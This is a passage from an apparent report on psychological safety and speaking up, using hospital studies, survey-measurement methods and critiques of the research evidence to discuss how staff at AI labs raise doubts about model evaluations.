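The best-known experiment on nurses' obedience took place on real wards, without the nurses knowing they were being studied. According to Simply Psychology, Charles Hofling and his colleagues (1966) had a man calling himself Dr Smith telephone 22 nurses on night duty at a psychiatric hospital. He asked each nurse to find a drug called Astroten, whose label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg, and told her to give a patient 20 mg. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived in about ten minutes.

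None of the nurses had met Dr Smith, hospital rules forbade giving drugs on a telephone order, and the drug wasn't on the ward's approved list. Even so, 21 of the 22 set out to give it. The pills were harmless, and a hidden observer stopped each nurse before a patient received any. When the researchers described the same situation to 33 nurses and student nurses in another hospital, 31 said they would refuse. These were different people, mostly students, with nothing at stake, so the comparison can't measure the gap between what nurses say they would do and what they do. But it is a reason to be careful with questionnaires that ask staff how they would act.

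The experiment shows silence less clearly than its reputation suggests. About half of the 21 nurses who complied hadn't noticed the overdose, so they had no concern about the dose to withhold and weren't silent about it in the sense used here. The others had noticed and assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. The nurses did describe pressure, saying that doctors became seriously annoyed when nurses refused them. They also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone. If so, a telephone order was no longer much of a warning sign.

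Rank and Jacobson (1977) also telephoned nurses with an overdose order, but only 2 of the 18 prepared to give the drug. The researchers had made three changes: the caller used the name of a real physician whom the nurses knew, the drug was Valium, which they also knew, and the nurses could consult colleagues.

Both samples are small, but chance is a poor explanation for the difference. The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap, running from about 77% to nearly 100% for Hofling's result and from about 1% to 35% for Rank and Jacobson's. Researchers would have to vary one condition at a time to find out which of the three changes mattered, because the studies differed in all three, as well as in hospital and decade. A nurse who knows Valium knows that the dose is dangerous, and is less likely to assume that the doctor knows something she doesn't. If she can talk to a colleague, she can check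 her judgement before she challenges anyone. The effect of the familiar name is harder to predict, because it makes the caller more credible but also means that she may have to face him the next day.

Even the 16 nurses who didn't comply may not have spoken up in any useful sense. They were counted by what they did with the drug, and a nurse can withhold a drug without telling the doctor that his order was dangerous. Still, the comparison suggests that a lab could, with little effort, try making sure that reviewers know the test and have a colleague on call. Somebody reviewing a test late at night, in an unfamiliar format and with nobody to ask, is in a position much like that of Hofling's nurses. These changes would put the reviewer closer to the position of Rank and Jacobson's nurses.

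### The death of Elaine Bromiley

Teachers of speaking up often cite the case of Elaine Bromiley, who died in 2005 after an emergency under anaesthesia. *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm* (Taylor, Columbus and colleagues, 2024) recounts the case. The team unexpectedly could neither insert a breathing tube nor get air into her lungs. The remaining option was a surgical airway, an opening cut through the front of the neck, which would probably have saved her, but the anaesthetist did not make one. An independent inquiry found that several members of the team knew she urgently needed surgical intervention, but their low status kept them from telling the doctors so directly.

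Staff had noticed the danger and judged it serious, but the process failed at the third of the five steps from a problem to a remedy. Unlike half of Hofling's nurses, these staff didn't lack knowledge, though witnesses who know how a case ended may remember being surer than they were. Taylor and colleagues write only that low status kept staff from speaking up directly, so they may have signalled their alarm in ways that the doctors didn't take in. Someone fighting to save a patient may have little attention left for a signal that needs interpreting. A doctor in Taylor and colleagues' own study said that "you get a sense of tunnel vision" at such moments.

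### Hints, questions and detours

Taylor and colleagues staged 13 simulated obstetric emergencies in which the obstetrician was secretly following a script. At five points the obstetrician made an error or behaved unprofessionally, for instance by asking for a drug that was unsafe for the patient or leaving during the crisis. The other 26 participants, including residents (doctors in specialist training), nurses and midwives, rarely challenged the obstetrician directly. Some went along with the errors, and others hinted at the problem.

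The obstetricians had expected plain objections at these points and found the lack of them unsettling. They realised only in the debriefing that many of their colleagues' remarks had been meant as challenges. This is some of the strongest evidence against hinting, because these doctors knew exactly when they were making a mistake and still missed many of the hints. A doctor who errs by accident would have less reason to look for them.

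The table lists these muted forms of challenge. The silent repair comes from the German simulation, the incident report comes from interviews with South Korean nurses, and the other hospital examples come from Taylor and colleagues. The lab examples are invented.

| Form | In a hospital | In an AI lab | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare fact | "The heart rate's been down at 60 for 3 min now" | "The refusal rate has dropped since Tuesday." | The listener takes it for an update |
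| A question | A resident asks "for my own learning because I don't know" | "Just so I understand, why did we skip the cyber tests?" | The senior person explains and carries on |
| An admission of discomfort | A resident asks the senior doctor to do the procedure | "I'd rather not sign this one off myself." | Somebody else signs it |
| A gesture | A nurse gets the pack for a caesarean ready | An engineer reserves computing time for a retest | Nobody asks what it's for |
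| A silent repair | Staff correct the problem without a word | An evaluator fixes a faulty test and posts only the new score | The same fault returns |
| A word to someone else | A nurse brings in the on-call obstetrician | A researcher tells a friend on another team | The person deciding never hears of it |
| A report | A nurse files an incident form | An evaluator opens a ticket | It arrives after the decision |

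Hints have advantages. Staff in the obstetric study wanted to avoid an argument in front of a frightened, conscious patient, and the senior doctors said afterwards that they too preferred subtle challenges. One obstetrician thought that good charge nurses teach the technique, for example by asking whether the doctor would like to move the patient to the operating room. A hint can also work immediately, as when the remark about the heart rate made a doctor stop waiting and act. Taylor and colleagues conclude that hospitals should teach senior staff to listen for hints as well as teaching juniors to be blunt. But their participants admitted that a tired or distracted leader can miss a hint.

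In *Facing hierarchy*, eight obstetric residents faced a supervisor whose error endangered a mother and her baby. Some only reported the clinical information, while others deliberately arranged the facts to sway the supervisor. The second approach takes more skill, but it still leaves the supervisor to draw the conclusion. If the junior never states that conclusion, the junior can later deny having disagreed and the supervisor can deny having been told.

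Taking a concern to somebody else can be sensible or useless, depending on who that is. Okuyama and colleagues found that nurses sometimes avoided the person involved and told a nurse manager instead, which counts as voice if the manager can act in time. The nurse who called in the on-call obstetrician reached someone with the power to help, but the patient's own doctor learned nothing about the disagreement.

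Filing a report is the most respectable way to avoid speaking up directly, and an organisation can easily mistake it for a healthy speak-up climate. Jeong and Kim (2023), in *South Korean Nurses' Experiences of Speaking up for Patient Safety*, interviewed 12 nurses from five strictly hierarchical hospitals. They concluded that Korean nurses mainly rely on the official incident reporting system when they should speak up directly. The nurses' remarks support this only in part. They said that their hospitals promoted reporting but had no speak-up system for staff, and that challenging doctors or senior nurses was hard. That is not quite the same as saying they filed reports instead. The hospitals' nursing departments had also chosen the nurses, who were experienced women in senior positions. One head nurse could now correct a doctor who skipped a sterile technique, but said that as a new nurse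 she "couldn't say anything".

Some of the nurses saw the weakness of relying on reports. One said the reporting system took a lot of time and money to change anything, whereas speaking up could correct a colleague's behaviour on the spot. Reports can still reveal a fault that recurs across many wards, but they are too slow to stop an injection that someone is about to give. An evaluator who files a ticket the day before a model ships has the same problem, unless she also tells someone who can delay the launch.

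## Measuring whether people feel able to speak up

A lab can't stage a mistake in front of every team and count who objects, so it mostly has to ask staff whether they would speak up. Surveys are cheap to run, but easy to score wrongly and even easier to misread. A good average can also hide the people the lab most needs to hear from, because confident colleagues may outnumber the frightened ones, and the frightened ones may skip the survey or quit.

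### Edmondson's seven statements

The standard measure is still the survey Edmondson gave to her 51 teams. Each member rates seven statements from 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate). The table paraphrases the last two.

| | Statement | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you. | Reversed |
| 2 | Members of this team are able to bring up problems and tough issues. | As answered |
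| 3 | People on this team sometimes reject others for being different. | Reversed |
| 4 | It is safe to take a risk on this team. | As answered |
| 5 | It is difficult to ask other members of this team for help. | Reversed |
| 6 | My teammates would not undermine my work on purpose. | As answered |
| 7 | This team appreciates my particular abilities and makes use of them. | As answered |

Each person's score is the average of their seven answers, with the answers to statements 1, 3 and 5 each subtracted from 8 so that a high number always means more safety. The team's score is the average across its members. If an engineer answers 2, 6, 3, 5, 2, 6 and 6, her answers to statements 1, 3 and 5 become 6, 5 and 6, and her score is 40 / 7, or 5.7. Without this reversal, it would be 4.3. Reversing also limits the effect of people who give the same answer to every statement, since someone who answers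 7 throughout scores 4.4 instead of 7.

A copy of the scale that circulates as a shared document lists the statements in a different order, starting with the one about taking risks, and scores them from 1 to 5. Anyone who reverses the scores for items 1, 3 and 5 on that copy will count a belief that it is safe to take risks as a sign of fear. A score's meaning also depends on the length of the scale. The publications team whose leader didn't want bad news scored 3.9, which is just below the middle of a seven-point scale but would be well above the middle of a five-point one.

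Companies that survey staff every month often cut the list to a single statement, and they lose a lot by it. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of how consistently people answer items meant to capture the same thing, was 0.82 for Edmondson's seven items. For k items of similar spread with an average correlation of r between them,

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

With seven items, an alpha of 0.82 implies an average correlation between items of about 0.39, which is also roughly the reliability of a single item. A single item is enough to start a conversation, but a half-point change in a small team's score on it from one month to the next is probably noise.

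Only the second statement is directly about raising problems, and all seven are about the respondent's own team. A lab could add a version of the second statement about the meeting where executives approve a launch, but this item would be untested.

### What an average hides

Suppose two teams of six rate the statement that members can bring up problems and tough issues.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
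| Answers | 6, 6, 5, 5, 2, 2 | 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| Average | 4.33 | 4.33 |
| Variance | 3.47 | 0.27 |
| Agreement | 0.13 | 0.93 |
| Members answering 3 or lower | 2 | 0 |

The agreement index for one seven-point item is

agreement = 1 − s² / 4,

where s² is the variance of the team's answers: add up the squared distances from the average and divide by one less than the number of people. For team A the squared distances total 17.33, and 17.33 / 5 is 3.47. The 4 is the variance one would expect if people answered at random, with all seven points equally likely, which is (7² − 1) / 12. An index of 1 means that everyone gave the same answer, and 0 means that the answers are as scattered as random ones. By convention, researchers want about 0.7 before they describe a team by its average.

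Two people on Team A probably wouldn't raise a problem, but the team's average hides this because their four colleagues gave high answers. If those two run the tests for dangerous capabilities, they may be the only people who would notice a faulty result. Everyone on Team B gave middling answers, which calls for a different response, perhaps a talk with the whole team about how it handles bad news.

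High agreement isn't good in itself, since six people who all answer 2 get a perfect agreement score of 1. The benchmark also inflates agreement scores, because real respondents rarely use the whole scale. If people tended to spread their answers evenly over only the top four points, the expected variance would be 1.25 rather than 4, and team B's agreement would fall from 0.93 to 0.79. Looking at the lowest answers alongside both figures is safest.

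### Asking what people noticed and what they did

Edmondson's statements measure beliefs, and a team can believe that speaking up is safe because nothing worrying has happened lately. The Speaking Up about Patient Safety Questionnaire, which Swiss researchers developed for hospitals, also covers recent events. *Speaking up about patient safety in psychiatric hospitals* (Schwappach and Niederhauser, 2019) describes its use with 817 staff in six institutions. Eleven items ask about the past four weeks, with answers ranging from "never" to "very often" (more than ten times). They form three scales, which measure how often staff noticed safety concerns, withheld them and raised them.

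| Scale | In the past four weeks, the respondent... | At least once |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns noticed | had a specific concern about patient safety | 65% |
| | saw an error that could harm a patient if nobody caught it | 45% |
| | noticed colleagues breaking an important safety rule | 47% |
| Voice withheld | kept a specific concern back | 25% |
| | kept back an idea for improving safety | 25% |
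| | stayed silent with information that might have prevented an incident | 13% |
| | didn't address a colleague who broke a safety rule | 25% |
| Voice given | raised a specific concern | 72% |
| | addressed a potentially harmful error | 61% |
| | addressed a colleague who broke a safety rule | 53% |
| | prevented an incident by raising a concern | 44% |

The 25% figure for people who withheld a concern (205 in total) understates the problem, because only people who had a concern could withhold one. If all 205 were among the 529 who reported having a concern, 39% of those with a concern withheld one at least once.

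Some of the answers are inconsistent, however. Only 365 people said they had seen a potentially harmful error, but 479 said they had addressed one. Some people may have counted older errors or ones a colleague had spotted. People may also remember their interventions better than the errors that prompted them, or like to report having intervened. Whatever the reason, a lab that used these questions shouldn't calculate its speaking-up rate by dividing concerns raised by concerns noticed.

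The other eleven items measure speak-up climate on a seven-point scale. Five cover psychological safety, such as whether supervisors react appropriately to a concern. Three cover encouragement, and three cover resignation, which is close to what this literature calls futility. Staff gave supervisors an average of 5.7 for reacting appropriately but only 4.3 for encouraging them to speak up. Managers rated the climate better than other staff did (5.5 against 5.2), so a lab should report the two groups separately. Nurses scored higher than doctors on sometimes becoming discouraged because nothing changed (3.0 against 2.1).

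The questionnaire also includes a vignette, a short description of a hypothetical lapse, and respondents rate how likely they would be to speak up about it. In the original, the lapse is a missed hand disinfection. A working group of nine psychiatric professionals thought this didn't fit their hospitals well and replaced it with a missed assessment of suicide risk. They kept the content of the other items so that the results would stay comparable. An AI lab could adapt the questionnaire in the same way, perhaps with a vignette about a colleague who presents a safety score without mentioning that the test questions had leaked into the training data.

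Answers to vignettes predict behaviour only weakly. In *Adaptation and validation of a Korean version of the speaking up about patient safety questionnaire*, Ahn and Kim (2024) surveyed 314 nurses and found a correlation of only 0.21 between how likely nurses said they would be to speak up in the vignette and how often they said they had recently spoken up.

The Korean results also show which behaviour a climate score tracks.

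| Climate scale | Correlation with voice withheld | Correlation with voice given |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | −0.31 | 0.12 |
| Encouragement | −0.39 | 0.12 |
| Resignation | 0.45 | 0.05 (not distinguishable from zero) |

A poor climate is associated with more silence, but a good one is barely associated with more speaking up. The link with silence fits the claim by Sherf and colleagues that psychological safety matters mainly for silence. The speaking-up results fit less well, because they expect people who think speaking up is useless to do it less, and resigned nurses spoke up about as often as the others. This may be because the behaviour scales count occasions, and resigned nurses noticed more concerns, which gave them more chances both to speak up and to hold back. The resignation scale also combines an item about speaking up being difficult, which could reflect fear, with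 one about nothing changing afterwards. Its alpha was 0.67, the lowest of the climate scales, so a lab trying to tell fear from futility should look at those items separately.

These nurses volunteered through blog posts, nursing organisations and social media, so their averages can't describe Korean nurses in general. Within the group, the 134 nurses with experience of patient-safety tasks noticed more concerns and spoke up more than the other 180, but they were also more discouraged that nothing changed (4.47 against 3.94 on the seven-point scale). If the same happens in AI companies, dedicated safety staff will speak up the most and also be the most discouraged.

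Large employers usually include a few items of this kind in a general staff survey. Duke Health's *Psychological Safety Culture Survey Technical Report* (2025) describes a six-item scale. Three of the items come from an older measure of teamwork, including one on whether staff settle disagreements by what is best for the patient rather than by who is right. Scores varied with role, shift, length of shift and years in the specialty. England's NHS Staff Survey has one item on whether staff feel safe to speak up about anything that concerns them and another on whether they are confident that the organisation would address it. These two items are a good model for a lab that can ask only two questions, because the first is mainly about fear of speaking up and the second about whether it seems futile. The US government's survey of federal employees has a narrower item on disclosing suspected violations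 of law without fear of reprisal, which suits a lab less well because a researcher with doubts about a test has usually seen nothing illegal.

### When more reports are good news

Many organisations count incident reports instead of asking staff whether they feel able to speak up. Edmondson's 1996 study of drug errors, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, shows the problem with this. She compared eight hospital units and expected the better-led ones, whose members worked well together, to make fewer errors, but they had more on record. The most likely explanation was that nurses in those units were willing to report and discuss mistakes, while nurses elsewhere hid them. A second researcher, who didn't know the error counts, visited the units and found large differences in how openly staff talked about errors, with more openness in the units that had higher counts. Eight units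 is a small sample, and some may really have made more mistakes, but the result is a strong warning against assuming that a low count means few errors.

The number of reports is the number of faults multiplied by the share of them that people report. A team with 30 faults that reports a fifth of them files 6 reports, and a team with 20 faults that reports four-fifths files 16. Judged by the number of reports alone, the second team looks almost three times worse, even though it has fewer faults and reports a larger share of them.

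To tell whether a rise in reports comes from more faults or more willingness to report them, a lab needs a second count that doesn't depend on that willingness. Suppose staff report 24 faults in evaluations in one quarter. An independent team rechecks a random sample of the evaluations and finds 10 faults, 4 of which staff had already reported. Staff therefore seem to catch and report about 40% of faults, which puts the total at about 24 / 0.4 = 60. Next quarter staff report 36 faults, and the recheck again finds 10, of which they had reported 6. The estimated total is still 60, so reports rose by half because staff reported a larger share of the faults, while the evaluations got no worse.

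These estimates are rough because the numbers are small, and they will be too low if both groups tend to find the same obvious faults. The method also works only for concrete errors, since a recheck can't show how many speculative worries people are keeping to themselves.

### The people missing from the results

Staff answer honestly only if they think nobody can trace their answers to them, which is hard to promise in a small team. A manager who learns that two of his six people answered 2 can probably guess which two. Averages can also reveal individual answers. If a team of six gains a member and its average falls from 4.33 to 4.00, the total has risen from 26 to 28. Unless someone else changed their answer, the newcomer answered 2. Breaking results down by role and length of service makes people even easier to identify.

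The usual way to protect respondents is to withhold results for groups below a minimum size, but merging small teams into larger groups hides the differences between teams that Edmondson found. An outside party could instead hold the answers, examine the spread of answers within each team, and tell the lab only which parts of the company need attention. Staff would then have to trust an outsider paid by the lab.

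*Why your team won't tell you what you need to know*, a lesson for managers of research software teams, rejects surveys altogether because it says members of an unsafe team won't answer honestly. That goes too far. A member of Edmondson's low-scoring publications team told her plainly what was wrong with its leader, and a quarter of the Swiss respondents admitted to withholding a concern. But they were talking to outside researchers, and a manager who collects the answers personally would probably learn less.

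Schwappach and Niederhauser invited 3,519 staff, and 23% completed the questionnaire. If none of the non-responders had withheld a concern in the past four weeks, the true share of staff who did so would be about 6%, and if all of them had, it would be about 83%. Neither extreme is believable, but we can't tell from the survey alone where the true share lies, because non-responders may be frightened, busy or content. A lab can at least compare response rates between teams. If nine people in ten answer in most teams and three in ten answer in one, somebody from outside that team should find out why before anyone quotes its score.

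The survey also misses staff who have left, and their absence improves the figures. If the two people who answered 2 in team A resign, the remaining answers are 6, 6, 5 and 5. The average rises from 4.33 to 5.50 and agreement from 0.13 to 0.92, although nothing about the team has improved. Whoever runs the survey should still consider leavers' last answers and count how many low scorers have left. It also helps to contact people some months after they leave, when they no longer need a reference, though those who still hold shares in the company may remain cautious.

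### Timing the first mention

The same lesson for software managers recommends watching behaviour instead: how quickly problems surface, whether people ask questions during meetings or only afterwards, and whether the same complaints return at every review. In its opening example, a programmer brings problems to his manager only once they have become crises, because she once told him to figure it out himself, which she doesn't remember. Her own impression of how approachable she is would be worthless as a measure, but a record of when problems were raised would show the delay.

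A lab can measure how readily people speak up by asking, after a launch or an incident, when each person first had a doubt and when they first told someone who could act on it. The share of doubts that people raise before the decision is a more useful figure than the typical delay. Suppose people took 0, 1, 2, 9 and 30 days to raise five doubts, and the launch decision came a week after each doubt arose. The median delay is only 2 days, but two of the five doubts were raised too late to affect the decision.

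The calculation should include doubts that people never raised. If a sixth person says in the review that she had a doubt and never raised it, her delay has no end date, but it can be counted as longer than all the others. Including it raises the median delay from 2 days to 5.5.

People misremember when they first had a doubt, especially once they know how things turned out. They will also adjust the date if it can embarrass them or their manager, so the figure is better used for learning than for appraising anyone. Searching private messages for earlier dates would be more accurate, but it would discourage staff from writing their doubts down.

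### The claim that 82% of AI workers keep quiet

In October 2026, results began to circulate from a survey of AI workers by Movchan Agency, a marketing agency. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that 82% of the AI workers surveyed said they had stayed quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% cited fear of losing their shares in the company.

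The 82% figure is not enough to support the article's headline, because the list of key findings doesn't include how many people answered, how the agency found them or what counted as an AI worker. If 50 respondents were picked at random, the margin of error would be about 11 points either way. Volunteers may have answered because the subject angers them, and a valid margin of error can't be calculated for such a sample. Marketing agencies also have a reason to publish surveys that journalists will repeat, though none of this shows that the figure is false.

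The wording is a bigger problem, because it puts three kinds of concern into one question. Someone who kept quiet about a flattering accuracy figure in a sales demonstration counts the same as someone who kept quiet about a failed safety test. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% had been silent about safety, 40% about capability and 57% about accuracy, and that the three were independent. Then 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.43, or 82%, would answer yes. The survey could therefore get its result even if most respondents had never hidden a safety concern. The question also specifies a reason for silence. People who said nothing because they thought speaking up would be useless should answer no, so the survey can't measure how common that reason is.

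The 82% figure is also not evidence that AI workers are more silent than hospital staff, because the Swiss figure of 25% covers four weeks and Movchan's question has no time limit. If a random quarter of staff, drawn separately each time, withheld a concern in every four-week period, 82% would have done so at least once within six periods, or less than half a year. In practice the same people tend to stay silent repeatedly, so it would take longer, but one should still expect a high figure for "ever" in almost any workplace.

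A lab could ask its staff better questions in a few minutes. In the past four weeks, did you have a concern about the safety of a model or test? Did you tell someone who could act on it? If not, was it because you feared the consequences, thought nothing would change, weren't sure enough, or assumed somebody else had raised it?

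## Judging how strong the evidence on psychological safety is

Most of the evidence on the effects of psychological safety comes from questionnaires, which can show that two things go together but are poor at showing why. Capezio, Barends and colleagues (2024) graded the research in *Psychological safety: An evidence review* for the CIPD, the British professional body for human resources. They gave their highest grades to randomised experiments and their lowest, D, to cross-sectional surveys, which question people only once. Most of the 89 studies they included got a D, and only eight got a B or better.

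Even so, the reviewers call the evidence "compelling" that psychological safety enables people to report mistakes and raise concerns. Their own grades support the weaker claim that people who feel safe also tend to do these things.

### When one person supplies both answers

Imagine an engineer who has had a bad week. She rates her team as unsafe, her manager as poor and her colleagues as reluctant to speak, and a week later she might have rated all three higher. Her answers move together although nothing about the team has changed. Researchers call this same-source bias. If mood or general goodwill supplies a share s of the variation in two ratings, and what remains of the ratings correlates at r, a survey will find

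observed correlation = s + (1 − s) × r.

If mood accounts for a quarter of the variation in both measures, the survey will show a correlation of 0.25 even when there is no real link between them, and 0.40 when the real correlation is 0.2.

Frazier and colleagues checked their pooled data for this bias by comparing samples in which one person rated both variables with samples in which different people rated each. When different people did the rating, the corrected correlation between psychological safety and good relations with the leader fell from 0.45 to 0.29 among individuals and from 0.44 to 0.15 among groups. Part of that drop may reflect honest disagreement, since a supervisor and a subordinate see different things. The correlation between psychological safety and job satisfaction was 0.54 when people answered everything at once and 0.25 when researchers asked at different times.

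For citizenship behaviour, which includes voice, neither the rater nor the timing made a detectable difference. The correlation was also much the same in countries where people tend to dislike uncertainty (0.30) and in those where they tolerate it (0.34). This is reassuring about the evidence on speaking up, though the team didn't run these checks on voice alone.

Researchers without a second rater often resort to Harman's single-factor test, which checks whether one factor accounts for more than half of the variance in all the answers. If it does, that is taken as a sign of bias. *Understanding the pathways to workplace flourishing* measured trust in leaders, psychological safety and flourishing with 13 questions at one sitting. The largest factor accounted for 34.7% of the variance, and the researchers concluded that bias was not a substantial problem.

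The test is too easy to pass. Suppose trust, safety and flourishing were unrelated, mood accounted for 30% of the variation in every answer, and the subject of the question accounted for another 25%. The largest factor would account for about 38% of the variation, well under the limit, yet mood alone would produce a correlation of about 0.46 between safety and flourishing.

### Success may make people feel safe

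A team whose last three releases went well has had little reason to blame anyone. Its members may feel safe because they succeeded, and a survey would show the same correlation if safety had caused the success. Speaking up can also make people feel safe. Someone raises a small doubt, her manager thanks her, and she gives the team a high score for psychological safety the following month.

Measuring the outcome later doesn't show that safety caused it. A team might do well in spring, feel safe in summer and do well again in autumn without safety having caused the autumn result. Researchers need to measure both at least twice and check which one predicts changes in the other. The six-month study by Sherf and colleagues did this and found no sign that the outcome affected safety, which makes it one of the better answers to this criticism.

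Experiments avoid the problem by changing something on purpose. Capezio and colleagues list a randomised study by Ashauer and Macan in which leaders gave teams mastery goals, which are about learning a task rather than looking competent at it. The goals raised psychological safety by 0.78 standard deviations, which put the average member of those teams above about 78% of the comparison group. This is good evidence that leaders can influence how safe people feel, but weaker evidence about the effects of feeling safe, because the experimenters randomised the goals rather than the feeling of safety, and the goals might have improved learning directly.

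### Missing studies and overlapping ideas

Journals prefer striking results. The studies in the pooled group data on performance average 85 teams, and at that size a correlation must exceed about 0.21 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. If journals published only significant results, they would leave out a study of that size that found a correlation of 0.1, even if that were the true value.

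Frazier and colleagues searched for unpublished work, which made up 39 of their 117 studies. Among individuals, the correlation between psychological safety and task performance was 0.54 in published studies and 0.19 in unpublished ones. For citizenship behaviour the gap was much smaller. Psychological safety also had a correlation of 0.40 with subjective ratings of performance and 0.07 with objective measures such as financial results. That difference is shaky, though, because it reverses in their regression, which considers several features of the studies at once.

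Of 49 checks of this kind, 11 showed a significant difference. Chance alone would produce two or three, so a study's design does affect its result, though less often than a determined sceptic might expect.

Another complaint is that psychological safety is only a new name for having a good boss. Frazier and colleagues tested this by measuring how much each one improves a prediction of citizenship behaviour that already includes the other.

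| Compared with psychological safety | Added by psychological safety | Added by the other idea |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in one's leader | 8 points | 2 points |
| Quality of the relationship with one's supervisor | 5 points | 10 points |

The figures are percentage points of variance. Psychological safety evidently isn't the same as trust in the leader, but a good working relationship with the supervisor predicts more of what psychological safety is supposed to predict. Individual surveys sometimes find much more overlap between psychological safety and trust. In one listed by Capezio and colleagues, psychological safety correlated at 0.69 with trust in the supervisor, compared with 0.39 for trust in leaders in the pooled data. Respondents to that survey may hardly have distinguished the two.

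### Can a team feel too safe?

The criticisms so far would make the benefits smaller than they look, but some researchers argue that psychological safety can also do harm. In *The limits of psychological safety*, Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli (2023) propose that a very safe climate worsens routine work by distracting people from the task, and that collective accountability can limit the damage.

The paper reports five studies. Psych Safety's notes on it give the samples as 474 employees of 11 knowledge-based companies, 301 nurses in one hospital, 365 employees in a biomedical start-up setting, 82 work units, and a retail chain's shops over about 800 store-years (a store-year is one shop observed for one year). Performance ratings came from supervisors or appraisals in the first four studies, while the retail study used secret shoppers and revenue per hour.

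The argument needs a curve that rises and then falls. In the equation

performance = a + b × safety + c × safety²,

that happens only if c is negative. According to Psych Safety, c was positive for six of the seven outcomes. In the three studies that say where performance starts to fall, the fall begins at the 97th percentile of safety or higher. In a sample of 301, that would leave nine people to carry the conclusion, and the paper gives no margin of error for the downturn. Psych Safety sells training in the very thing that Eldor and colleagues criticise, but the sign of a coefficient is easy for others to check. The firm's own conclusion is a modest one, that the paper neither establishes a decline nor rules it out.

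None of the five studies measured whether anybody raised a concern. In Knowledge at Wharton's *The downside of psychological safety in the workplace*, Cappelli rightly says that you don't want a nurse trying out a new way to administer medicine, but a nurse who follows the protocol exactly can still say that the dose looks wrong. Cappelli and Eldor told managers in *Harvard Business Review* in 2024 that avoiding very high psychological safety is simpler than strengthening accountability. A lab that took this advice would risk hearing fewer warnings to prevent a decline that nobody has clearly demonstrated.

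### Comfort and effort

The finding in *Slacking Off in Comfort* (Deng, Leung and colleagues, 2019) is harder to dismiss because they did measure voice. They surveyed 347 employees in 80 Chinese work groups and had supervisors rate how much each group spoke up, so the people who rated psychological safety did not also rate voice.

Psychological safety was linked to more voice through lower fear of failure, but to less voice through lower work motivation. A group one point higher on safety was 0.33 points lower on fear of failure, and each point of fear went with 0.54 points less voice. Multiplying these gives a gain in voice of 0.18. The safer group was also 0.42 points lower on work motivation, and each point of motivation went with 0.34 points more voice. This gives a loss of 0.14, which nearly cancels the gain. For learning behaviour, the loss (0.22) was larger than the gain (0.16).

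However, "work motivation" here meant long hours. Employees rated themselves on things like whether they got to work before their colleagues and went home after them, so the lower scores may only mean that people who feel safe go home on time. Deng and colleagues blame the loss of motivation on weaker accountability, but as Psych Safety points out, they didn't measure accountability. Their voice scale also asked about recommendations and ideas for new projects, which are suggestions rather than warnings.

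In an experiment that followed the survey, 288 undergraduates in 96 groups of three brainstormed ways to improve teaching. Groups in the unsafe condition had to pick their worst performer after a practice task, criticise that person and send them away for a while. The experiment therefore compared pleasant groups with nasty ones, and it doesn't show what happens when a pleasant group becomes more pleasant. Safety reduced motivation only in groups told that their firm prized individual effort, where safe groups scored 4.90 on a seven-point scale and unsafe groups scored 5.20. Across all groups, the drop was too small to distinguish from chance.

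Lost effort could still matter for safety concerns, because a speculative risk takes far more work to support than a concrete error does. If comfort made people less willing to do that work, speculative concerns would suffer first. Nobody has tested this, and one could equally argue that a researcher would start sooner in a team that didn't mind her being wrong.

### Safe enough to cheat

Psychological safety lets people say risky things, which may include suggesting that the team leave out a result. In *Thick as Thieves*, Pearsall and Ellis (2011) studied 126 teams. According to Quartz's *Psychology can explain why wildly successful teams get tempted*, these were teams of management students who graded a piece of their own coursework and could cheat by giving themselves top marks. Teams inclined to judge an act by its results made more unethical decisions than teams inclined to follow rules,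 and the effect of judging by results was stronger where members felt safe with each other.

According to the British Psychological Society, the researchers caution that cheating on coursework involves low stakes. This is also a single study of students. But its logic applies to a lab better than that of the studies on routine output. If five people who built an evaluation trust each other completely, one of them can propose dropping an awkward test without fear of being reported. All five may rate their team highly on psychological safety, and a reviewer from another team would be a better safeguard than a sixth member they trust just as much.

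*Fostering Ethical Conduct Through Psychological Safety*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article that Edmondson co-wrote, provides evidence in the other direction. It found that people with lower psychological safety scores were less likely to report unethical conduct through effective channels. They also observed more of it, which makes the result hard to interpret. Fear may have kept them quiet, or seeing misconduct go unpunished may have made them feel unsafe. This result and Pearsall and Ellis's can both be true, because Pearsall and Ellis studied what teams do together, while the article studied what individuals do about conduct they witness.

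### The reply that accountability is missing

Defenders of psychological safety say it was never meant to work alone. Edmondson and Kerrissey write that in uncertain conditions "superb performance requires a commitment to both high standards and psychological safety". Eldor and colleagues partly agree, since they expect accountability to prevent the harm they describe.

The reply is reasonable, but it can be used to explain away any bad result unless somebody measures accountability too. Higgins, Dobrow and colleagues (2022) measured both in *When is psychological safety helpful in organizations?*, which followed 545 New York City public schools through three yearly surveys with more than 170,000 responses from teachers. Schools were less likely to meet their federal performance target where teachers felt safer, and more likely to meet it where teachers felt more accountable. The best combination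 over time was relatively low safety with relatively high accountability, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that without accountability a comfortable school may become a "complaining zone", where people talk freely about things that don't improve the work.

Psych Safety notes several limits of the study. The "low" schools still averaged 2.6 on a four-point scale, so the study can't show that frightened teachers do better. The target was a contested pass-or-fail measure based on test scores. Teachers mostly work alone in their classrooms, whereas theories of psychological safety concern people who depend on each other. These objections are fair, but the result still doesn't support combining high safety with high accountability. The research by Eldor and colleagues doesn't support it either, since by Psych Safety's count the pattern they predicted for accountability appeared in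 only one of the four outcomes they tested.

What people are accountable for also affects whether they raise safety concerns. An evaluator responsible for meeting the launch date has a reason to keep a doubt to herself, while one responsible for the accuracy of the results has a reason to mention it. A survey that measures only how accountable people feel would miss this difference.

### Grading the claims

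In the table below, "well supported" means several independent studies agree and the usual biases probably don't explain the result. "Suggestive" means there is some direct evidence but another explanation remains plausible, or the result rests on one or two unusual samples. An "unsupported" claim may still be true.

| Claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Teams in the same organisation differ in how safe they feel | Well supported | Members of a team answered alike in Edmondson's company, and members of a group did so in the survey by Deng and colleagues |
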